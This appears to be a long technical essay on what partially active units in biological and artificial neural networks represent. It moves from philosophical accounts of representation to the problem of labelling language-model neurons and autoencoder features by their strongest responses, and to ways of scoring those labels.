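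Fred Dretske argued that what a state represents depends on its function. According to Salay's summary of his view in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors* (2011), a state represents something if the two occur together, one helps to cause the other, and the state has the function of carrying information about that thing. Evolution or learning supplies the function. For example, an animal may have an internal signal that occurs whenever a certain dangerous object is near. As the animal learns to avoid the object, the signal comes to control its movements and so acquires the function of indicating the object.

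On this account, a partial response has content if it helped the unit acquire its function. We rarely know that history for a brain cell, but we know more about it for artificial networks. Backpropagation changes a unit's outgoing connection in proportion to the unit's activation and the error at the receiving unit. If the errors are similar, 50 activations of 2 change the connection as much as 10 activations of 10, so partial responses contribute to training as well as peaks. By the same reasoning, the hidden units in the shading network cannot have the function of indicating bars, because no bars appeared in training.

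In Ruth Millikan's account, a state's content depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that explains why the animal has that response. A frog's snap at a small, dark, moving object feeds the frog only if the object is edible, so the signal that triggers the snap means roughly "food there", even though an inedible pellet would also produce that signal. If the frog snaps only when the firing rate exceeds some level, lower rates have no content for the snapping system. They could still have content for another system, such as one that turns the frog towards movement.

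Eliasmith's theory requires both encoding, which is how the stimulus determines the firing rates, and decoding, which is how later stages recover a value from them. In simplified form, the recovered value is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i$$

Suppose two cells fire at $b + 2x$ and $b - 2x$ spikes per second, where $x$ is a bar's tilt in degrees and $b$ depends on its brightness. If $x$ is 5 and $b$ is 30, the rates are 40 and 20. A reader that multiplies the rates by ¼ and −¼ and adds the results recovers the tilt, 5, while a reader with weights of ½ and ½ recovers the brightness value, 30. The second cell's rate of 20 contributes to both results but isn't enough to determine either by itself.

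These accounts assume that a sensory signal is about some property of the world. In 1996 the philosopher Kathleen Akins questioned this, using the skin's temperature receptors as an example. When the skin warms up, a warmth receptor fires rapidly, then slows to slightly above its original rate. When the heat is removed, it falls silent before gradually recovering. No firing rate corresponds to a particular temperature, which is partly why lukewarm water feels warmer to a hand that has been in cold water than to one that has been in hot water.

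Akins called such receptors "narcissistic" because their signals concern what matters to the animal, such as whether something is too hot to touch. A moderate response would be a poor measurement of temperature but could still be useful. Akins's conclusion that such sensory systems do not represent at all seems too strong, since a signal could represent that the skin is becoming dangerously hot. But the example shows that an orderly tuning curve may reflect the experimenter's choice of dimension more than anything the animal needs to measure.

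### Does a detector merely react?

William Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, objected to calling detectors representations. He criticized the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi (2018) explains in *Representation Re-construed* that this idea would apply to edge-detecting cells in V1, but also to the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap.

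Salay describes one of Ramsey's main examples, bacteria that contain magnetic particles responding to the direction of north. In their habitat, north leads to the deeper, oxygen-free water where they live. Dretske held that the particles represent oxygen-free water. Ramsey replied that they only link the surroundings to the bacterium's propulsion, and that nothing in the bacterium uses them to find anything out. Salay compares this to salt dissolving in water. An observer could infer from the dissolving salt that a liquid is present, but the salt would dissolve whether or not anyone made the inference.

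If Ramsey is right, graded filters have no better claim to represent anything than detectors do. A cell whose firing rate follows the tilt of a bar reacts in finer steps, but it still only reacts. Some philosophers look for an additional condition in shared structure, such as the match between a map's layout and a landscape. Facchin argues that this condition cannot separate representing from reacting, because some receptors meet even its most demanding version. Filters may fit the condition better than detectors, since their many levels can be ordered like the values they measure and a detector has only two, but on Facchin's argument this would not show that they represent those values.

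Salay goes further than Ramsey and argues that no account could justify calling neurons detectors. Being a detector means having a role in a larger system. A magnetised rod, for example, is a metal detector only if someone uses it as one. So a neuron is a detector only if the surrounding system can use the information it carries. But neuroscientists were trying to explain that ability by calling neurons detectors, so the explanation is circular. Salay also quotes the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who spent more than ten years interpreting patterns of brain activity as representations of odours before deciding that the concept of representation was the problem.

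The circularity argument works only if using information requires the abilities of a whole animal, but something much simpler can use it. A unit in the next layer of a network only adds up its weighted inputs, and training has set the weights because those inputs helped to reduce errors. The unit uses the information without understanding anything. Salay could reply that this is just more causation, in which case the disagreement is partly about the word "use". The argument and the shading network's projective fields still support the more modest conclusion that nobody can establish that a cell is a detector by studying that cell alone.

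Other philosophers defend a broad use of "representation". Akagi keeps the idea that Ramsey criticised but restricts it to systems we view as organisms, which rules out dissolving salt but leaves the units of artificial networks in doubt. *Strong Liberal Representationalism* argues that many detectors are representations, and points out that they are not purely passive, because the behaviour they trigger helps to define them. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that scientists should not exclude simple detectors yet, because nobody knows which properties will help to explain cognition.

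Whether partial responses carry usable information doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved. Even if the bacterium's particles only link its surroundings to its propulsion, we can still ask whether a weak pull on them changes its course.

### Codes and their readers

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argued that talk of neural codes confuses what an experimenter knows with what is available to the brain. An experimenter who varies only the tilt of a bar may find that 20 spikes per second "encodes" a tilt of 21 degrees. In an experiment that varied only contrast, the same rate would "encode" a contrast. The experimenter knows which property is being varied, but the firing rate does not carry that information.

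Schultz and Gava, two of the critics Brette responded to in *Neural coding* (2019), agreed that it would be wrong to say heart cells encode running speed, even though their firing rate depends on it. Brette asked what makes a similar correlation in the brain a code. An encoding needs a reader that already knows how the signals relate to the world, and Brette thinks theories of the brain should explain that knowledge instead of assuming it.

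De Wit and colleagues suggested asking what the brain can decode from neural activity, rather than what an experimenter can. Brette objected that decoding means turning a signal back into the original message, and that the brain never turns its spikes back into stimulus values. Lehky, who had built the shading network with Sejnowski, proposed with Sereno that the relations among a population's responses could form a code without reference to anything outside. Brette replied that these relations exist, but only an observer notices them.

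A downstream component can use a signal without translating it, though Brette is right that "decode" is often a metaphor. For example, the attention heads that help predict line breaks compare the character count with the line width without converting either into a written number. Brette also objects that the brain's connections form loops, which do not fit a chain from stimulus to code to behaviour. This objection matters less for a typical image network, where activity passes through the layers in one direction.

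### Where a detector and a filter differ

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish four properties that researchers look for when they claim that a response $r$ represents a feature $s$. Three of them depend on statistical relations:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)} \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

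$I$ is the information that two variables share, $H$ is entropy, and $n$ stands for other features, such as contrast. Sensitivity is high if the response reveals the feature $s$. Specificity is high if $s$ explains most of the variation in the response. Invariance is high if other features make little difference once $s$ is fixed. The fourth property, functionality, is causal and means that later processes use the information.

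We can apply these measures to two noiseless cells, a feature detector and a graded filter. Suppose a bar is equally likely to have any of eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart. The detector fires only when the bar is vertical. The filter fires most for a vertical bar and less as the bar tilts, equally in both directions, so it has five possible firing rates.

| | Detector | Filter |
|---|---|---|
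| Sensitivity to whether the bar is vertical | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity to whether the bar is vertical | 1 | 0.24 |
| Sensitivity to orientation | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Specificity to orientation | 1 | 1 |

Both cells' responses show whether the bar is vertical. The filter's responses have an entropy of 2.25 bits, of which only 0.54 bits concern that question. The other 1.7 bits are irrelevant if the filter is considered a vertical detector, but count as information about tilt if it is considered a filter. The table doesn't show which description is right, because that depends on how the responses are used. If a reader responds only to the filter's highest rate, the filter works as a detector for that reader.

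A cell's partial response could also represent certainty, as Barlow proposed, or orientation. If it represents certainty, the firing rate should fall when a vertical bar becomes harder to see. If it represents orientation, the same fall is a distortion that other cells must correct. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which the responses of individual V1 cells changed with contrast, but a decoder could recover orientation from the population at different contrasts.

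Researchers can sometimes tell whether neural activity represents a value or a degree of certainty by altering the activity and observing how behaviour changes. Stimulating cells in MT changes the direction of motion that monkeys report, while stimulating the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) changes how quickly they report a direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that MT represents direction and LIP represents the strength of the evidence for it.

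The scores also depend on which features an experimenter considers. Pohl and colleagues imagine testing whether a brain response represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. Including ripe green apples would reveal the mistake.

A unit can score high on all four properties without representing a feature in the ordinary sense. When the typist in Pitkow and Meister's example is working, the neuron that moves the thumb is sensitive and specific to the gaps between words, it is invariant to handwriting, and the typing depends on it. Yet most people would call its activity a command to move. Pohl and colleagues set motor commands aside and say that their framework does not aim to define representation. Ward (2026) argues that states that direct action need their own account, based on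 how they help a system achieve a particular outcome as conditions vary.

### Is the whole response profile the content?

If we say that a unit represents everything it responds to, each at its own level of activity, we avoid choosing a preferred stimulus but say almost nothing about the unit's content. For any noiseless unit, we can define a feature as "whichever stimuli produce this response". The unit will then have perfect sensitivity and specificity to that feature, whatever the stimuli are, because the definition only redescribes the unit's responses.

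Some combinations are more informative. Pohl and colleagues describe a response that occurs when exactly one of two features is present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, the response gives no information about either feature alone, but it shows whether exactly one is present. This short rule predicts every response, including those to new cases. A list such as "snow at high levels, dogs at lower ones" follows no such rule unless snow and dogs share something that the list leaves out.

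Treating a unit's whole response profile as its content also makes error hard to define. Some face cells respond to whatever appears where a body implies a face should be. If a cell's content includes everything that regularly drives it, these cells represent "a face, or something in a face's place", and their response to a hat in that position counts as correct.

Random errors are still possible. In the earlier example, a bar tilted 28 degrees produces 9.2 spikes in half a second on average. If it happens to produce 13, the response fits a bar tilted about 23 degrees, so it misrepresents the tilt by 5 degrees. But this assumes a rule for converting spikes into degrees, and we have to look at whatever reads the unit's response to know which rule applies. Pohl and colleagues add that when someone reports 25 degrees for a stimulus at 30, the cause could be a misrepresentation or a later process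 that interfered with an accurate representation.

If a unit is described as a detector, any response without its preferred stimulus is a false alarm. By that standard, AlexNet's monarch neuron was nearly always wrong. A high error rate alone doesn't rule out the description. Burnt toast may set off a smoke alarm much more often than fire does, but the alarm still signals fire because people installed it for that purpose. There is no comparable evidence that later layers use the neuron specifically to detect monarchs, so its errors count against calling it a monarch detector.

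If we define a unit's content by what its readers use it for, we can again say when a response is wrong, but one unit can then have several contents. *The retina is a somatosensory organ* describes a hypothetical visual cell that responds only to long, rope-like shapes, and notes that neuroscientists could disagree about its function. Suppose one part of a monkey's brain uses the cell to avoid snakes and another uses it to find vines to grasp. When the monkey sees a vine, the response is a false alarm for the first system and correct for the second. Choosing either snakes or vines as the cell's real content would be arbitrary.

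Treating a unit as having several contents is inconvenient, particularly in an artificial network, where thousands of later units may read the same one. Most of these later units also combine its output with many other inputs, so the content may belong to the combination. Even so, this account fits the evidence better than assigning each unit a single content or counting everything that drives it. The unit's response profile limits the information it can pass on, because its output alone cannot distinguish stimuli that produce the same response. Within that limit, each later unit may use some differences in the response and ignore others.

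## How should an interpreter describe what a unit encodes?

If later units use different parts of a unit's response, a short label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" covers only some of what the unit conveys. People or language models still write most labels as a single phrase or sentence, after looking at the unit's strongest responses. Descriptions that also cover weaker responses exist, but they take more work to produce, and the accuracy of any description is hard to measure.

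### Labels from the strongest responses

Interpreters usually label a unit by what the examples that activate it most strongly have in common, and more elaborate methods often start from the same examples. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes one of these methods, which searches for a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that fits the unit better than any single concept.

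An interpreter can also synthesise an input instead of searching for one, as Karantzas and colleagues did to find the most and least exciting images for visual cells. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applies the same technique to neurons in a language model. Anyone who then names the neuron after the synthesised input makes the assumption Teller criticised.

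Text that activates a feature more strongly does not necessarily produce a better label. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a method for generating text that activates a chosen autoencoder feature. For 31 per cent of the 512 features tested, the generated text activated the feature more strongly than any text in a 10-million-token collection. But labels based on the generated text predicted the features' activity less well than labels based on text from the collection.

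### An illusion in BERT

Top examples also depend on which texts an interpreter searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked what songs meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. An interpreter who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and missed the other patterns.

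Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of random sets. They also found one in 82 per cent of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction in BERT's activity, so by this test the neurons were no more meaningful than random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences.

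Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the ten sentences from each form a different cluster. Annotators may have imagined some of the patterns.

Looking at the whole range gave more reliable results. The researchers divided each neuron's range into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each. For about 1.6 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words, the word's frequency either rose steadily across the fifths in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. Chance would produce a steady trend in a single collection only 1.7 per cent of the time, and would almost never produce the same trend in all four. These neurons therefore encode something that holds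 across collections, though a reader of their top ten sentences might miss it.

The result concerns neurons in an old model and may not apply equally to autoencoder features. Templeton and colleagues compared features in Claude 3 Sonnet with the neurons in all the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, and randomly sampled neurons were much harder to interpret than randomly sampled features.

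### A label that scores 0.92

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 both to write labels for neurons and to check them, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

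A label can score highly and still describe the weaker responses poorly. Suppose a feature responds to eight short texts. The first two mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the next four mention other bridges, and the last two mention no bridge. The table shows the real activations and those predicted from two possible labels.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
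| Real activation | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "The Golden Gate Bridge" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bridges, especially the Golden Gate" | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If $a_i$ is the real activation on text $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the predicted one, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

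where the bars mark averages. For the narrow label, this gives $112.5/\sqrt{98.9 \times 150} = 0.92$, so the label accounts for 85 per cent of the variation. Yet it predicts 0 for all six of the weaker texts and explains none of the variation among them. The score barely reflects this failure because most of the total variation comes from the gap between the two strong activations and the rest. A later unit that responds in proportion to the activation would get 39 per cent of its signal from the four texts about other bridges.

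The broader label scores 0.99 and explains 86 per cent of the variation among the six weaker texts. But an interpreter who saw only the narrow label's score of 0.92 would have little reason to look for a better label.

The choice of test texts can hide the problem. To save money, researchers often score a label on the strongest examples and random ones. Most units of this kind are rarely active, so nearly all the random texts have an activation of zero. If we score the narrow label only on texts 1, 2, 7 and 8, its correlation rises above 0.99.

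This may be why many of GPT-4's labels looked better than they were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that even the most confident labels had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts in their labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) attributes the gap between these error rates and the labels' high scores to the mixture of top and random examples.

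### Examples from the whole range

One remedy is to also show the labelling model examples that activate the unit more weakly, as Bricken and colleagues did. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They had a language model label each of more than 500 autoencoder features from 40 texts. They tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 that did not.

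In the detection test, a language model used the label to judge which texts activated the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the marked words in a text activated the feature. The table shows the median accuracy.

| Texts used to write the label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 72% | 73% |
| Random activating texts | 74% | 76% |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 74% | 77% |
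| None (a random label) | 51% | 51% |

The average gain is small because labels based on the strongest texts were better at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature, but worse at recognising texts that activated it weakly. The other labels also became less accurate at low activations, though less steeply.

The texts that activated one feature most strongly led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. A sample from the whole range of activations led to a label that also mentioned zones, cushions and words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 74 to 93 per cent. For another feature, the strongest texts led to a label about food and leftovers, which was 89 per cent accurate. The whole-range sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. The food feature's weaker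 activations may still have been meaningful, because the labelling model may just have had too few clear examples to find the pattern.

Researchers still differ in which examples they use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline that shows the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses only each feature's strongest contexts to describe and score it, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses up to 12 of each feature's highest-ranked examples.

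Another approach is to test the label by looking for counterexamples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that tests its own label by writing new texts, including borderline cases and adversarial texts. The agent then revises the label, by default up to three times. Borderline cases are useful for studying partial responses because they are more likely than random text to activate the feature weakly.

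### A description for each range

One description may not fit both a unit's strong and weak responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) therefore described each part of a neuron's range separately. For each neuron in the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, a program sorted the activations above zero into five ranges. For each range, it then searched for the logical formula of three concepts that best overlapped with the image regions where the activation fell within that range. A shortcut cut the search from more than an hour per neuron to less than two minutes.

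The lowest range had the highest average overlap, 0.27 compared with 0.09 in the highest range, but this was misleading because many of its formulas were combinations such as "black or blue or grey", which cover part of almost any picture. The researchers found the same sort of formula in untrained networks, so they called ranges with such formulas "unspecialised". Among 128 neurons, the lowest range was unspecialised in 93 per cent, the second in 37 per cent, the third in 1 per cent, and the higher ranges in none.

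For these neurons, moderate responses usually matched particular concepts and only the weakest did not. The matches were loose, with an average overlap of 0.12 in the middle range. A range labelled unspecialised could still carry information about something missing from the list of concepts, so the label does not prove that later layers ignore that range.

Some neurons responded to related things throughout their range. One responded to streets at every activation level, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Lower activations tended to come from the surroundings of the object that produced the higher ones. This may be partly because, in image networks, a filter positioned beside an object still takes in part of it. Other neurons responded to completely different things at different levels, including one that responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

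La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85 per cent of the neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that considered just the highest activations found this in 31 per cent. Both figures depend on people's judgement of which concepts are related, but the difference is large. A linear explanation, which gives each concept its own weight, can cover these different activation levels in one formula.

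### Several labels for one unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups a unit's examples by topic instead of by activation. The method selects 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by content, and has a language model label each group. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it several labels, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

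To test a label, the researchers had a language model write texts that fitted it, then measured how reliably these texts activated the unit more than unrelated texts did. Guessing would score 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, while the single labels from OpenAI's method scored 0.64.

This comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five scores is likely to be high partly by luck. The best of five labels taken at random from other neurons still scored 0.65. The best of PRISM's five labels clearly beat that, so PRISM often found at least one good description. But its labels averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single label. For autoencoder features, even PRISM's best of five did no better than another method's single label.

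PRISM describes more fully what a unit's strong responses have in common, but leaves out the other 99 per cent of the range. A neuron that responds strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs could still get five labels about snow.

### Which scores can we trust?

A useful score should fall when a label is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" gets a perfect score if we check only whether the label fits the pictures that activate the neuron, and "dog" gets one if we check only whether the pictures that fit the label activate the neuron. The overlap measure used in network dissection gives 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet".

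The researchers turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 scoring methods. They started with a correct label for each unit and the list of inputs the label applied to. In one test, they removed half of these inputs at random to imitate a label that was too narrow. In the other, they added an equal number of wrong inputs to imitate a label that was too broad. A method passed if its score fell noticeably in more than 90 per cent of cases.

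Only five methods passed. They were ordinary correlation, the overlap measure, and three others called cosine similarity, the F1 score and AUPRC. Among the methods that failed:

- Checking only the inputs that activate a unit most never caught a label that was too broad.
- Correlation on a mixture of top and random examples caught a label that was too broad in only 60 per cent of cases.
- The two measures used to evaluate PRISM caught a label that was too narrow in only 53 and 60 per cent of cases. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to describe weaker responses, because top examples tend to produce labels that are too narrow.

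Rank correlation, which compares ranks instead of activations, failed both tests because most units are silent on most inputs, and those inputs largely determine the score. It is therefore not a reliable solution to the problem in the bridge example, even though it gives a much wider gap between the labels there than comparing activations does, with 0.77 for the narrow label and 0.94 for the broader one.

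Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as a minimum requirement. Ordinary correlation passes them and scores the narrow bridge label lower than the broader one, but the narrow label still gets 0.92. A single score does not show which part of the range a label misses. Reporting a score for each part of the range would show this.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. They varied the collection of texts, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. For all four scores they examined, these choices together caused more variation than the design of the autoencoder did. When they drew new random examples from the same collection, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance for three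 of the four scores. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so they did not reveal this instability.

Some differences between collections are expected, since an encyclopedia contains little that a feature for computer code would respond to. But the scores also differed between two collections of general web text. Testing a label on several collections is still good advice five years after the BERT study.

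A label's score can even be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues autoencoder features. Texts that activated a feature had 1.9 marked words on average, and texts that did not had 3.6. A rule based only on the number of marks in a text and the number that inactive texts carried was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the language models that had read the labels.

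Chen's finding means that a score of 84 per cent is not, by itself, evidence that a label is good. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting the marks, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. In another test, on ordinary text without these clues, a model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it read the right labels and 0.01 when it read labels from other features. The labels therefore carry information, but much less than the stored scores suggest.

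A label that scores well on existing text may still fail on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features whose labels scored above 0.9, but none of the features responded to new texts that a language model wrote to fit them. In three cases, this may be because the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature. The study also found features that responded reliably to new text and looked easy to interpret, but whose labels scored low.

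### What a full description would contain

A full description would start with the distribution of the unit's responses, including its baseline, how often it is active and how its activations spread between the baseline and the maximum. From this, a reader can tell whether an activation of 3 is rare or typical for that unit, and how much of the unit's total output comes from each range of activations.

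The interpreter would then describe what drives each range, with random examples from that range and from more than one collection of inputs. If the unit can fall below its baseline, the interpreter would also describe what suppresses it. If a range has no clear theme, the interpreter should say so, because a vague phrase that covers everything makes the whole label less accurate, as in the food example. The examples should also include near misses. Paulo and colleagues note that many current labels cannot distinguish a feature from others that closely resemble it.

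A list of the inputs that activate a unit does not show how later units use each range of its activation. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it could help count sentences. Tracing the neuron's projective field could distinguish these, and range masking would show whether later units use weak activations differently from strong ones.

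Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple theme. Across many features, those with poor input labels had slightly more predictable effects on the output than those with good ones. An interpreter who labels such features only by their inputs might wrongly conclude that they have no clear function.

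Finally, the interpreter should report how accurately the description predicts the unit's activity on new inputs, separately for each range. The interpreter should compare this accuracy with that of a label from another unit and with the best accuracy possible without a label. These comparisons would catch the kind of problem Chen found.

Few descriptions come close to capturing what a unit encodes. Curve neuron 379 in InceptionV1 has one of them, but a researcher had to sort more than 800 images by hand to describe that one neuron.

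### When a short label is enough

Short labels are popular mainly because there are so many units to describe. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their method could label a million features for about \$200. At that rate, labelling the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about \$6,800. Checking the labels with a detection test that uses 100 texts per feature would, by their estimates, raise the total to about \$200,000, and testing five ranges with 100 texts each would raise it to about \$1 million. These are 2024 prices, but the cost would still grow with the number of ranges.

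Paulo and colleagues also defend simple labels on statistical grounds. A typical feature is inactive on almost all text, so they argue that knowing when it is active, and assuming its average activation at those times, could account for most of the variation in its activation. As with the binary transcoders, this works well only if the active values are close together.

A short label is enough for finding a unit again or searching a catalogue for candidates. If the label is slightly too narrow, the interpreter may miss some useful units but can look more closely at the ones that turn up. A short label also suits an alarm that goes off only at high activations, if someone has tested how often the alarm is false. If an autoencoder's threshold removes a feature's weak activations before anything else can use them, the feature's label need not describe them.

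Steering a model is a less certain case, because a label based on inputs may not predict what a feature does to the output. Researchers usually steer by forcing a feature to a high value, so its strong responses seem like the right guide to labeling it. They should still test the feature's effect before relying on the label.

A label based only on a unit's strongest responses is not enough to explain how a network reached a particular answer, because many of the units involved will be only partly active. It is also a poor basis for claiming that a unit played no part in an answer. An auditor who looked only for features labelled "bridge" might overlook a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that was weakly active on a text about another bridge.

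The loss matters most when someone plans to remove a unit. If an engineer deleted ResNet-50's neuron 136 because its label mentioned only snow and skiing, they would not know from the label that the change could also affect how the network classifies dogs.
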